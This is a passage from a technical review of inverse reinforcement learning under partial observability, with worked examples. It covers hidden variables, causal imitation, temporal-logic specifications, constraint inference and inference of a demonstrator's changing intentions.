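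If the learner has the expert's controller, Choi and Kim look for a reward under which no small change to the controller would improve it. In a problem where an agent must ask a priest which of two places is heaven, the simplest version of this method would have to compare about 4.6 × 10¹⁵ alternatives. Choi and Kim used a theorem from POMDP planning to reduce this to 3,260 and solved the problem in about six seconds.

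The inferred reward can still be wrong. In another problem, a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks to sample. The learned reward made both the expert's controller and a much worse one optimal. Under the true reward, the expert's return was about 21.1, and the worse controller's was 13.4 lower.

If the learner has only recordings, it estimates a reward, solves the resulting POMDP, compares the solution with the expert's behaviour, and revises the estimate. Choi and Kim tested three versions of this method with 2,000 recordings per problem. Two of them matched the expert in four of the five problems. On the rover problem, all three earned between 20.0 and 20.9 when the researchers supplied 11 suitable features. With a separate feature for each of the 1,024 combinations of state and action, the best version earned 19.1 and the worst earned −26.4. On average, solving the intermediate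 POMDPs took 79 per cent of the computing time, and the slowest runs took more than eight hours.

Djeumou and colleagues apply maximum causal entropy to POMDPs with tens of thousands of states, whereas most earlier methods handled only tens. The optimisation problem is convex in an MDP, where any local optimum is global, but not in a POMDP, so their algorithm solves a series of linear approximations and guarantees only a locally optimal policy. It can also take a known temporal-logic requirement as input.

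They also stress the information asymmetry between an expert and a learner that sees less. Even if the learner knew the true reward, its best behaviour might not resemble the expert's. Suppose the expert in the tiger problem can see through the doors, so it never listens and always opens the safe one. A learner that can't see through them and copies the expert by not listening has to open a door at random, for an average reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. To do well, it has to listen, which the expert never demonstrated.

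### A blood pressure reading missing from the record

Medical records often omit things the doctor knew. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which doctors always give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the others. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, but the dataset doesn't record anyone's blood pressure.

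The learner therefore sees similar patients receive B three times as often as A. Under the Boltzmann model with α = 1, it infers that B's Q-value is higher than A's by ln 3, or about 1.10. It treats the expert's choices of A, a quarter of the total, as errors, although all of them were sound. A system that maximised the inferred reward would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

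Benac and colleagues note that the data fit two explanations equally well. Either some doctors chose badly, or they responded to something missing from the record. Someone who trusts the record will prefer the first explanation, but the researchers prefer the second because they trust the doctors.

Repeated decisions about the same patient can provide more evidence. Suppose a patient's blood pressure stays low for five decisions, and the doctor chooses A every time. If each A were an independent error with probability 1/4, this would happen to about one patient in 1,000, but in the example it happens to one in four. This suggests that something lasting affects the choice, though it could be the doctor's habits rather than the patient's condition.

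The method that Benac and colleagues propose looks for the smallest change to the reward, made separately for each episode, that would make the recorded actions look optimal. It first runs ordinary IRL on the recorded observations to find a base reward shared by all episodes. It then freezes this reward and adds an adjustment to each episode n:

r(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ)·zₙ(k, a).

Here x is the recorded observation. Each κ is close to 1 for observations near a point μₖ and close to 0 elsewhere. The number zₙ(k, a) raises or lowers the reward for action a near that point. The method penalises the sum of the absolute values of these numbers once per episode, so an adjustment that explains several decisions adds no more to the penalty than one of the same size that explains a single decision.

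The size of the numbers is meaningful because the height of the bumps is fixed. If the method could also scale the bumps, it could make them a thousand times taller and the numbers a thousand times smaller without changing the reward.

In the blood pressure example, suppose each episode has one decision and we want the model to give the doctor's choice a probability of 95 per cent, still with α = 1. The chosen treatment then needs an advantage of ln 19, or about 2.94. B already has an advantage of 1.10, so the adjustment for a patient who received B is 1.85. For a patient who received A it is 4.04, because it must first cancel B's advantage. The average adjustment is about 2.4. If the record included blood pressure, the base reward could explain both choices and the adjustments could be close to zero.

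Benac and colleagues tested the method in three kinds of setting. In the navigation tasks, the learner saw only the agent's position, while the expert also knew a hidden bit that determined whether to turn left or right in a central square. Two further tasks had a second turn, which depended on the same bit in one task and on a separate bit in the other. Each task had 500 demonstrations.

The cancer simulator also supplied 500 demonstrations, each with up to 30 monthly decisions about chemotherapy. The researchers hid different parts of the patient's state from the learner. The third setting used real records of 1,684 intensive care stays by patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, clinicians gave fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither.

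The table shows how often each model predicted the expert's action. The navigation results include only decisions in the regions where the hidden bits mattered.

| Setting | What the learner saw | Ordinary IRL | With adjustments | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One turn | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Two turns, same bit | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Two turns, separate bits | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
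| Cancer | All but one tissue measure | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The adjustments are mostly the size one would expect. Both navigation tasks with one hidden bit need adjustments of about the same size, and the task with two hidden bits needs an adjustment more than twice as large. In intensive care, adding variables that barely help predict treatment hardly changes the size of the adjustment, while adding the useful ones cuts it by more than half.

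The gains in accuracy are much weaker evidence, because the method fits each episode's adjustment to that episode's own actions. In intensive care, it used 30 bumps and four actions, which gives 120 adjustable numbers per stay, while the average stay has only about 59 decisions. The penalty pushes many of the numbers towards zero, but a model this flexible would predict many of the actions even if they were mistakes.

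The method therefore measures how much information may be missing but doesn't recover it. An adjustment that favours A might reflect low blood pressure, an allergy or something the doctor noticed at the bedside, since any of these could lead to the same treatment. The method can't detect a hidden fact that didn't affect any decision. The remaining adjustment size of 5.63 also doesn't prove that clinicians knew something missing from the record, since inconsistent habits would require adjustments too. Benac and colleagues suggest using a large value as a reason to collect better data or treat later analyses with caution.

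### Steps the camera missed

When the camera loses sight of the expert, the learner can ignore the missing steps. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, reports that Bogert and Doshi did this in 2014, computing feature counts only for states the learner could observe. Ignoring them avoids guessing what happened, but it gives the learner no direct evidence about a brown drying tile behind a wall and discards clues such as how long the expert was out of sight.

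In later work, Bogert and colleagues kept these steps and used expectation–maximisation, a general method for fitting models to incomplete data. The learner uses its current reward to calculate how probable each hidden path is, given what it saw before and after the gap. It then fits a new reward to the resulting average feature counts, and repeats both calculations until the reward stops changing.

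Suppose an expert passes behind a wall by one of two routes. The route over the brown tile always takes four steps. The plain route usually takes two, but slips make it take four steps 10 per cent of the time. In eight of ten demonstrations, the expert reappears after four steps.

The learner first assumes that the expert is equally likely to pick either route. Under that assumption, the probability that the expert took the brown route is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 91 per cent, after a four-step absence and zero after a two-step absence. The expected share of trips over the brown tile is therefore 0.8 × 0.91, or about 73 per cent, so the learner raises the reward for brown until its model predicts that share. Repeating the calculation gives 77 per cent, and the estimate settles at about 78 per cent, where the model predicts four-step absences as often as they occurred.

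Timing was the only evidence in this example. If both routes always took four steps, the learner would stay at its initial 50 per cent however many demonstrations it had. The method also requires knowing how often the robot slips, and in larger problems it can settle on a reward that is only locally the best fit.

Bogert's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications* develops IRL with hidden variables for robots that must learn the behaviour of other agents they encounter. These robots have little control over what they see.

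### When imitation is still possible

A learner can sometimes do as well as the expert without seeing everything the expert used. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) illustrates this with a driver who reacts to car horns and a learner that has cameras but no microphone.

In their simplified model, three bits describe the traffic in front, behind and to the side, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The horn sounds when an odd number of them are 1. The driver acts when the horn sounds, which is always correct and earns a reward of 1. A learner with cameras on all sides can count the bits and do the same without hearing the horn. If it has no side camera, the missing bit makes the count odd or even with equal probability, so every policy earns 0.5 on average, no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees.

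Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning With Unobserved Confounders*, found the general condition under which a learner can match the expert in a single decision. They use a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The learner needs a set of variables Z, visible before it acts, that accounts for every link between the expert's action and the outcome other than the action's own effect. It can then match the expert by copying P(action|Z). In the driving example, the three camera views form such a set. Without the side view, the driver's action still carries information about the side traffic, which also affects the reward.

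If no such set exists, the graph alone cannot guarantee success, but imitation may still be possible in particular cases. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) notes that Zhang and colleagues also gave a practical method for some of these cases. Its example of an impossible case is a learner that must copy a driver without knowing the speed limit.

When a task involves several decisions, checking each one separately is not enough. In a second example from Kumor and colleagues, the expert's first action copies a hidden bit U₁. The expert and the learner then both see whether U₁ equals a second hidden bit U₂, and the expert's second action reports the answer. The reward depends on both actions and U₂, and the expert always earns 1. The learner can copy the second action perfectly but has to guess the first, and it earns 0.5 because the expert's second action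 is right only in combination with the expert's first.

Kumor and colleagues therefore check the decisions from last to first, each time assuming the learner will make all the later ones. This order also reveals cases where a later action makes an earlier mistake harmless. They prove their test is necessary and sufficient for a given causal graph.

Someone has to supply that graph, including the hidden variables. The guarantee also covers only the learner's performance, so in the horn example a learner can perform as well as the driver without inferring what the driver wants.

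### Can history replace the missing information?

A learner may be able to work out a hidden fact while it acts. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which a hidden context stays fixed throughout each episode. The expert knows the context, and the learner can infer it from the episode's history.

Whether this works depends on how the learner trains. An off-policy method, such as behavioural cloning, learns only from the recorded demonstrations. An on-policy method also runs its own policy during training, so it learns from the situations its actions create. Maximum entropy IRL is on-policy in this sense, because it compares its current policy's behaviour with the expert's.

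In the simplest test, one of five levers is correct in each episode, and the expert usually pulls it. After each pull, the learner sees a plus or minus sign that is sometimes wrong. The learner starts with no information about which lever is correct, so it first pulls one at random.

Suppose the expert makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time and the signs are wrong 20 per cent of the time. The learner pulls lever 1 and sees a minus. A minus is four times as likely if lever 1 is wrong as if it is right, so a learner that uses this evidence properly lowers the probability that lever 1 is right from 20 to about 6 per cent.

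A learner trained only on recordings also treats its own pull as evidence of which lever is correct. In the recordings, the expert pulled a lever with probability 0.9 when it was correct and 0.1/4 = 0.025 when a particular other lever was correct. If the learner pulls lever 1, the pull therefore seems to favour lever 1 over each other lever by 36 to 1, which outweighs the minus sign. The learner raises its probability that lever 1 is correct to 69 per cent and will probably pull it again, which seems to confirm the choice.

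Swamy and colleagues call this latching. Where it occurred, the off-policy learner kept pulling its first lever and succeeded in only a fifth of the episodes, even with 2,000 steps of feedback. Small changes in the error rates could determine whether it succeeded. It succeeded with a wider range of feedback when the expert made more mistakes, because the expert's choices were then weaker evidence. The on-policy learner matched the expert whenever the signs carried any information.

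They prove a general version of this result. If the history eventually reveals enough about the context and the learner can recover from early mistakes, on-policy methods can match the expert's average reward over a long episode. For off-policy methods, the bound adds up errors from the whole episode, and in some tasks the early errors do lasting damage. The result concerns performance, so it doesn't show that IRL would recover the expert's reward function.

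They also trained simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert could see. In one task, the learner could tell whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and in the other it learned the target after 200 steps. Behavioural cloning performed worse in both tasks when it was given the last five steps of history. DAgger, an on-policy method in which the expert labels the situations the learner reaches, did not perform worse with history, and eventually predicted the expert's actions better with it than without it. Each result is an average of only four runs.

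Trying a wrong lever does no lasting harm, but a driver or a doctor may not be able to undo an early mistake. History is also useless if the hidden fact changes at every step and leaves no lasting trace, as when the side traffic in the horn example is a new random bit each time. Low blood pressure may last for hours, so a learner has a better chance of inferring it if it affects other measurements in the record.

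## What does a specification given in advance add to demonstrations?

Suppose the water in the charger example lies beside the shortest route instead of across it. An expert five steps from the charger has no reason to get wet, whether or not the drying rule exists. With a reward of 1 for charging and γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.66. Stepping into the water and out again adds two steps, so without a drying rule that route is worth 0.9⁶, or 0.53. A Boltzmann-rational expert with α = 50 would therefore wade about once in 500 trips.

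A drying rule would make wading even rarer, but the difference is almost impossible to detect, because a hundred trips without a wade are at most 1.2 times as probable with the rule as without it. If the robot later works on a map where the shortest route crosses water, it will have learned almost nothing from these demonstrations about drying off before charging, though a person who knows the rule could state it in one sentence.

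Another remedy is to ask the expert for demonstrations in a different environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learner that can choose among environments with different dynamics. It tries them all in turn until its estimate of the reward is reliable, then requests demonstrations where it expects to learn most. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward. In the charger example, blocking the dry route would force the expert to wade, and a learner with the right memory could then discover the drying rule. But the expert has to be available, and someone has to include a suitable map among the choices.

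### A stated task on a partly demonstrated map

*Learning from Demonstrations with High-Level Side Information* (Wen, Papusha and Topcu, 2017) gives the learner an LTL formula along with the demonstrations. A robot on a 10-by-10 grid must visit two green cells in either order and finish on a yellow cell without touching a red one. A six-node finite automaton can check this formula. Four nodes record which green cells the robot has visited, and the other two record success and failure. Every demonstration starts from the same blue cell, and none enters the upper right corner of the map.

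Wen and colleagues compared three learners. One had no formula and observed only the robot's position. It learned mainly to repeat demonstrated moves, and its weights for visiting green cells and avoiding red ones had the wrong sign. Another used the formula's automaton to build the product MDP, whose states recorded which green cells the robot had already visited. This learner was much more likely to complete the task, but it still gave little weight to avoiding red cells and did worst in the upper right corner.

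The remaining learner also calculated how likely its current policy was to complete the task from each starting cell. This probability is 1 in the success node and 0 in the failure node, and everywhere else it is its average over the possible next states. The learner summed the probabilities for the starting cells, multiplied the sum by an adjustable weight, and added the result to the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. Its probability of completing the task then averaged 99.9 per cent, and was 96.2 per cent from the worst starting cell.

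When Wen and colleagues varied the weight on task success, the average probability of success changed greatly but the likelihood of the demonstrations hardly changed. The demonstrations were therefore about equally consistent with safe and unsafe behaviour in the corner the expert never visited, and the formula determined which behaviour was learned there.

### Requiring success when the robot cannot see everything

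A robot with a limited view may break a rule by accident even if it knows the rule. As Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Partial Information*, point out, a yes-or-no requirement makes little sense in that situation. Their learner instead receives an LTL formula φ and a threshold λ, and looks for a reward and a policy that meet three conditions:

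- The policy's expected return under the learned reward equals the expert's average return.
- The policy satisfies φ with probability at least λ.
- No other policy that meets these requirements has a higher causal entropy.

In an MDP, a solver can handle the return and the entropy by working with visit counts instead of policies. Let μ(s) be the expected discounted number of visits to state s, and ν(s, a) the number of times the robot takes action a there. The return is linear in these counts and the entropy is concave. The counts must also balance, because the robot can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from another:

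μ(s) = μ₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′, a)·ν(s′, a),

where μ₀(s) is the probability of starting in s and the sum runs over all s′ and a. This gives a convex problem. A POMDP adds a further constraint, because the robot has to act the same way in states that look the same:

ν(s, a) = μ(s) Σ O(z|s)·σ(a|z).

Here O(z|s) is the probability of observing z in state s, σ(a|z) is the probability that the robot chooses a after observing z, and the sum runs over all observations z. The constraint multiplies two unknowns, μ and σ, which makes the problem nonconvex.

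For example, suppose cells A and B look identical. A robot that always goes left visits A four times and B once, while a robot that always goes right visits A once and B four times. In a convex problem, the average of two valid solutions is also valid. The average of these two has 2.5 visits to each cell, with the robot going left on 80 per cent of its visits to A and 20 per cent of its visits to B. No robot could do this without telling the cells apart, so the problem is not convex.

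Djeumou and colleagues solve a series of linear programs instead. Each one replaces the product μσ with an approximation around the latest solution, μ̂ and σ̂:

μσ ≈ μ̂σ + (μ − μ̂)σ̂.

If a visit count rises from 2 to 2.2 and an action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.505, the true product is 1.111 and the approximation gives 1.110. The error is the product of the two changes, so it stays small if the policy changes slowly. The solver therefore limits the change in each action probability, at first to about 1 per cent. It also allows slight violations of the approximate constraints, with a large penalty, so that every linear program has a solution.

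Small errors could still build up over many rounds, so after each round the solver keeps only the new policy and recalculates its exact visit counts from the balance equation. If the exact objective has improved, the solver accepts the policy and allows a larger change next time. Otherwise, it goes back to the previous policy and tries a smaller change.

To include the formula, the solver builds the product of the POMDP and the formula's automaton and finds the states where success is certain. The probability of satisfying φ is the probability of ever reaching one of these states. This calculation needs a separate set of undiscounted visit counts, because with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a success that is certain to happen after 20 steps would count as only 0.12.

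The linear program enforces the threshold λ less strictly than the problem statement suggests. It requires only that the success probability plus a shortfall Γ is at least λ, and the published experiments apply a penalty of 10 per unit of shortfall. If λ = 0.95 and the policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the penalty is 1.5. Allowing a shortfall means the program still has a solution when no policy can meet the threshold, but it also means the robot may not meet it.

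The automaton doesn't record evidence about where the robot is, so Djeumou and colleagues add a finite-state controller. They pair each state of the problem with each of the controller's memory states and search for a memoryless policy on the enlarged problem. With ten memory states, a maze with 17 states becomes a problem with 161.

The formula applies to the true state of the world, so the robot may not know whether it has broken the rule. *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Bozkurt and Pajic, 2021) applies temporal rules to the robot's beliefs instead. For example, a rule can require the estimated probability of being in an unsafe area to eventually fall below 0.1 and remain below it. The method needs a known reward and doesn't use demonstrations.

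### What the rule changed in the experiments

In the maze, a corridor along the top connects three passages. The middle passage leads to the exit and the other two to traps. The robot sees only the walls around it, so six cells inside the passages look the same. The specification required the robot to avoid the traps with a probability of at least 0.9. The learner received ten demonstrations from an expert that either always knew its position or had the same limited view as the robot.

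Without the rule, a memoryless robot earned 57 per cent less reward when it learned from the fully informed expert than when it learned from the expert who shared its view. With a ten-state memory, the gap was 18 per cent. With the rule, the choice of expert made almost no difference. A fully informed expert may show the robot little about what to do when it is lost, like an expert who can see through the doors in the tiger problem.

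The rule also helped when the expert and the robot had the same view. Djeumou and colleagues tested the method with 5, 10 and 15 demonstrations, and the rule improved performance most when there were few.

Djeumou and colleagues also compared their method with a version of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy to behave so much like the expert that a classifier can't tell them apart. They trained the GAIL policy with a full view of the maze, then had it act on a belief about the robot's position. Their method outperformed GAIL in every case except when the robot had neither memory nor the rule. GAIL never received the rule, so in the cases where their method did, some of its advantage may come from the rule rather than the algorithm.

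In the maze task, a short rule and a penalty for each step could replace the demonstrations entirely, because the designers already knew enough about the task. In a further test with no demonstrations and only the rule against traps, the robot mostly stood still, which kept it out of the traps. When the researchers added the step penalty, it earned 47.83, the best possible return for a robot with its limited view. With a different rule, to reach the exit with a probability of at least 0.95, the robot earned 28.63 because extra steps carried no penalty. Adding the step penalty raised this to 47.83 again. Demonstrations are more useful when the designer doesn't know how the expert weighs competing drawbacks.

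The rule's effect varied in the other problems. In Avoid, the robot must reach an exit without being detected by two players who patrol unknown routes. The learner without the rule concentrated on staying hidden and failed to learn the task, while the learner with the rule found an optimal policy. In Intercept, where the robot must catch a player before it escapes, the rule made no difference. The reward features could already express this task, and the robot needed no memory to do it well.

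The table compares the new solver with SARSOP, an established POMDP solver that works with beliefs. Each had up to one hour to find a good policy for a known reward.

| Problem | States | New solver: reward | Time (s) | SARSOP: reward | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, no memory | 17 | 39.24 | 0.1 | 47.83 | 0.24 |
| Maze, 10 memory states | 161 | 46.32 | 2.04 | Not applicable | – |
| Rocks | 550 | 19.68 | 12.2 | 19.83 | 0.05 |
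| Avoid, small grid | 2,241 | 9.86 | 14.63 | 9.86 | 210.47 |
| Evade, small grid | 2,081 | 96.79 | 26.25 | 95.28 | 3,600 |
| Avoid, large grid | 19,797 | 9.72 | 3,503 | None found | – |
| Evade, large grid | 36,361 | 94.97 | 3,600 | None found | – |

SARSOP is clearly better on the smallest problems, but it found no solution within the hour on the largest ones. These times are for a single known reward, whereas IRL has to solve the problem again each time it revises its estimate of the reward. In the maze, adding the rule cut iterations by a factor of eight but running time by a factor of only about three, because the rule nearly doubled the number of variables.

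The most realistic test used a simulated ground vehicle in a village, built with the Unity game engine. The model had 3,350 states and 944 observations. The vehicle could see four grid cells in each direction and recognised the terrain correctly 90 per cent of the time. An expert drove it by remote control in ten demonstrations, and was supposed to prefer roads to grass and grass to gravel, but often drove over gravel. The researchers then gave the learner a rule that it must, with a probability of at least 0.9, avoid gravel until it reached the goal.

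The robot reached one of its targets without touching gravel when it had the rule, but drove over gravel when it didn't. Djeumou and colleagues report a difference of 294 per cent in total reward, and their plots show the learner with the rule ahead. They chose the reward used for this measurement, which subtracts 30 for a gravel cell and only 2 for a grass cell. The rule therefore gave the learner information about the largest penalty in the test. The result shows that a rule can correct careless demonstrations, but it doesn't show that a rule helps a learner infer preferences the rule leaves out.

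### Asking which sequences succeed

A teacher who can't write a formula for the task may still be able to judge whether an attempt succeeded. In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020) build an automaton from such judgments. The learner proposes a sequence of subgoals, such as "water, then charger". The demonstrator carries it out and reports whether the environment registers a success. If it does, the demonstrator records several more runs of that sequence.

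The learner chooses its questions using L*, a standard algorithm for identifying automata. L* fills in a table of beginnings and endings like the one in WFA-IRL, and each entry records a success or failure. Once the table yields an automaton, the learner builds the product MDP and trains a neural network to predict the reward. If the resulting policy doesn't succeed often enough, the learner looks for a sequence that the automaton classifies wrongly and asks more questions.

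The test used a simulated aircraft flying over four types of region. In the hardest task, it had to visit regions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0 in exactly that order. The method found the correct automaton for all three test tasks within three rounds. On ten new maps, it completed the hardest task 96 per cent of the time. IRL without memory succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts at this task and at most 2 per cent of attempts at each of the other two.

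Memarian and colleagues also tested a learner with one memory bit for each type of region, recording whether the aircraft had visited it. This learner succeeded 93 per cent of the time on the easiest task but only 11 per cent on the hardest. The hardest task needed a different kind of memory, because all four bits are already on before the final visit to region 0 and so can't record that visit.

These questions can establish the drying rule even if the expert would never wade voluntarily. The demonstrator walks through the water, goes straight to the charger and reports a failure. On a real robot, though, this test might mean charging the robot while it is wet. The number of questions also grows with the task. The automaton for the hardest task has seven nodes and four labels, so even a compact L* table has about 29 beginnings and up to seven endings. That gives up to about 200 sequences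 to check, though some would be duplicates.

The method also treats a sequence as a failure if the demonstrator can't carry it out. For example, if the training map has no path from water to a drying tile, the learner would record "water, drying tile, charger" as a failure, although it would be correct on another map.

### Inferring prohibitions from shortcuts not taken

Sometimes the designer knows the reward but not the constraints. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) assume that the expert maximises a known, simple reward subject to unknown hard constraints. They look for the constraints that would make the demonstrations most probable, and test the method on simulated behaviour and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle.

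In a deterministic environment, maximum entropy IRL gives each trajectory a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. A constraint removes some trajectories and, as in the score for pass-or-fail rules, multiplies the probabilities of the rest by the same factor, here 1/(1 − m), where m is the total probability of the removed trajectories. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most total probability without removing any demonstration. The algorithm starts with no constraints and adds the best one at each round.

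Suppose the known reward predicts that 60 per cent of trajectories cross a certain tile, but none of ten demonstrations do. Forbidding that tile makes each demonstration 2.5 times as probable, and all ten together about 9,500 times as probable. If the reward predicts that only 1 per cent of trajectories cross the tile, forbidding it makes all ten together only 1.1 times as probable. When an expert avoids an attractive shortcut, that is strong evidence that the shortcut is forbidden, but the method can learn almost nothing about tiles the expert had no reason to visit.

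*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. An expert might avoid a tile because it is forbidden or only because it is unpleasant. Methods that infer constraints therefore usually assume a known reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the maximum-entropy version also assumes that every demonstration obeys the constraints. If an expert slips onto a forbidden tile even once, the method can no longer infer that the tile is forbidden.

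*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) represents constraints as a set of forbidden state–action pairs. If the states are only positions, the set can forbid entering lava, but it can't forbid charging while wet unless an automaton tracks wetness. Researchers are still developing this approach, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) presents the same exponential model of trajectories as background for its own method.

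### When the rule is incomplete or conflicts with the demonstrations

Demonstrations can sometimes make up for a missing part of the specification. Wen and colleagues removed the requirement to avoid red cells and retrained their learner. Measured against the full task, the robot did only slightly worse overall, though its chances of success were much lower from some cells near obstacles. It could learn from the demonstrations to avoid red cells because one of its reward features measured contact with red cells.

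They warn that this works only if the missing requirement needs no extra memory. In the charger task, the learner can still infer a penalty for red tiles if the designer leaves out the lava rule. But if the drying rule is missing, the automaton has no Wet node, and no choice of rewards can make up for that. The learner would then need to infer the missing memory from the demonstrations, using methods like those for learning reward machines.

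A correct rule can also come with a threshold that no policy can meet. Suppose the only route crosses two cells, each with an independent 6 per cent chance of being gravel that the robot can't recognise. Even the best policy avoids gravel with a probability of only 0.94², or about 0.88, which is below a threshold of 0.9.

The rule may also conflict with what the expert does. Suppose the expert breaks the rule in 20 per cent of demonstrations, the threshold λ is 0.95, and one of the reward features counts violations. No policy can match the expert's violations and also meet the threshold. If the threshold were strict, the learner would break the rule in at most 5 per cent of its runs. Each update would raise the reward for violations to close the gap with the expert, but the gap would never close, so the reward would keep growing.

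The soft threshold lets the updates settle, but the resulting reward is misleading. If each run is treated as a single choice between obeying and breaking the rule, a maximum-causal-entropy learner without the specification explains the expert's 80–20 split by giving a violation a reward of −ln 4, or about −1.4. A specification that penalizes shortfall at 10 per unit adds a penalty of 10 to each violation while the robot is below the threshold. To match the same split, the learner has to offset this penalty by raising the reward for a violation to about 8.6.

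The robot would then still break the rule 20 per cent of the time, as if it had never received the specification. If someone later reused the learned reward without the specification, the robot would break the rule more than 99.9 per cent of the time. These figures assume that training continues until the updates settle and that a feature measures violations exactly. If no feature reflects violations, matching the expert's features doesn't force the learner to copy the expert's violations, and the rule can change the learner's behaviour without distorting the reward in this way.

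The Unity experiment was similar in some ways, with a feature for gravel, demonstrations that crossed gravel and a rule against crossing it. The robot avoided gravel while the rule was in force, but this tests the reward and the rule together. Anyone who wants to reuse such a reward elsewhere should also test it on its own.

A simple check before training is to count how many demonstrations satisfy the formula. If the true success rate were 95 per cent, eight or fewer successes in ten demonstrations would occur about 9 per cent of the time, so seeing this would be only weak evidence of a problem. Eighty or fewer in a hundred would occur about once in ten million times. The count can't show whether the expert was careless or unlucky, or whether the designer wrote the wrong formula, so someone would need to look at the failures.

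### Writing the rule correctly

Temporal logic is precise, but people can misread it. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) calls itself the first study of misconceptions about linear temporal logic (LTL). It reports three written surveys and a think-aloud round, carried out over two years with researchers and learners. Participants translated between formulas and English in both directions. They also matched formulas with particular sequences of events, which helps to separate confusion about the notation from confusion about what it means. The study identified recurring misconceptions, and the think-aloud round gave further evidence of them.

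Such a mistake can easily arise with the word "until". In its strong sense, "no gravel until the goal" requires the robot to reach the goal, while in its weak sense the robot can also satisfy the formula by staying off gravel forever. Djeumou and colleagues write that their gravel rule doesn't necessarily require the robot to reach the goal, which is the weak reading. But they define "eventually goal" as "true until goal", which only works with the strong reading, because "true" always holds and so every trajectory would satisfy the weak version. Under their definition, the gravel rule therefore does require the robot to reach the goal.

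The drying rule in the charger task, "if blue, then not yellow until brown", allows the same mistake. A robot that charges first and then wades home satisfies the rule under the weak "until", but under the strong "until" it must still reach a brown tile on the way. If every demonstration ends at the charger, all the successful ones satisfy both versions, so counting successes would not reveal the mistake. A designer could catch it by writing out the trip home as an example and checking whether the formula accepts it.

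## How are a demonstrator's changing intentions and private beliefs inferred?

An expert walks four tiles along a corridor towards a charger, then changes goal and walks four tiles back towards a corner that needs inspecting. The expert has a strong preference at every step. But a learner that assumes one fixed reward infers that the expert has no preference, as with the courier at the junction, because the demonstration contains four moves right and four moves left on the same tiles.

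A demonstrator's false belief can mislead the learner just as badly. If an expert makes long detours around lava because it wrongly thinks the floor is slippery, a learner that assumes the expert's beliefs are correct will overestimate how strongly the expert wants to avoid lava.

### A hidden intention that selects the reward

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) describes the expert in the corridor with a hidden-intention MDP, which adds to an ordinary MDP a finite set of intentions, each with its own reward function r_z. At step t the expert has one intention z_t and follows the Boltzmann model for that intention's reward. The learner sees the states and actions but not the intentions. Unlike the node of a reward machine, which the labels fully determine, an intention can also change for reasons that nobody recorded.

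The model calculates the Q-values for each intention as if that intention would last forever, so it assumes that the expert never plans for a change of intention. An expert who means to inspect the corner and then charge might choose a route that suits both goals, and neither reward would explain that route on its own.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) alternates between inferring the demonstrator's intentions and inferring the rewards. The learner could work out the likely intention from the moves if the rewards were known, and could apply ordinary IRL to each group of steps if it were known when each intention was active. The paper alternates between the two using expectation–maximisation, which Bogert and colleagues used for steps hidden behind a wall.

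Suppose the learner first guesses that the expert in the corridor moves right 60 per cent of the time when it wants to charge and left 60 per cent of the time when it wants to inspect. Suppose also that the expert keeps the same intention from one move to the next 90 per cent of the time, and that both intentions are equally likely at the start.

The expectation step estimates which intention was active at each move. A forward pass uses evidence from the moves so far, and a backward pass adds evidence from later moves. After four moves to the right, the forward pass gives a 76 per cent probability that the expert intended to charge. The backward pass lowers this to 57 per cent because the next four moves are to the left, so the expert may already have been about to turn.

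The maximisation step refits each reward, weighting every move by these probabilities. The fourth move counts as 0.57 of a charging move and 0.43 of an inspecting one. With these weights, 64 per cent of the charging moves go right, so the learner raises its guess from 60 to 64 per cent and repeats both steps. The table compares the first round with a later one, when the guess has reached 90 per cent.

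| Move | Direction | Probability of charging, first round | Probability of charging, later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 68% | 99% |
| 2 | Right | 68% | 99% |
| 3 | Right | 64% | 99% |
| 4 | Right | 57% | 90% |
| 5 | Left | 43% | 10% |
| 6 | Left | 36% | 1% |
| 7 | Left | 32% | 1% |
| 8 | Left | 32% | 1% |

The later round raises the guess to 97 per cent, and further rounds bring it close to 100 per cent. In the full method, the learner also re-estimates how often the expert changes its intention.

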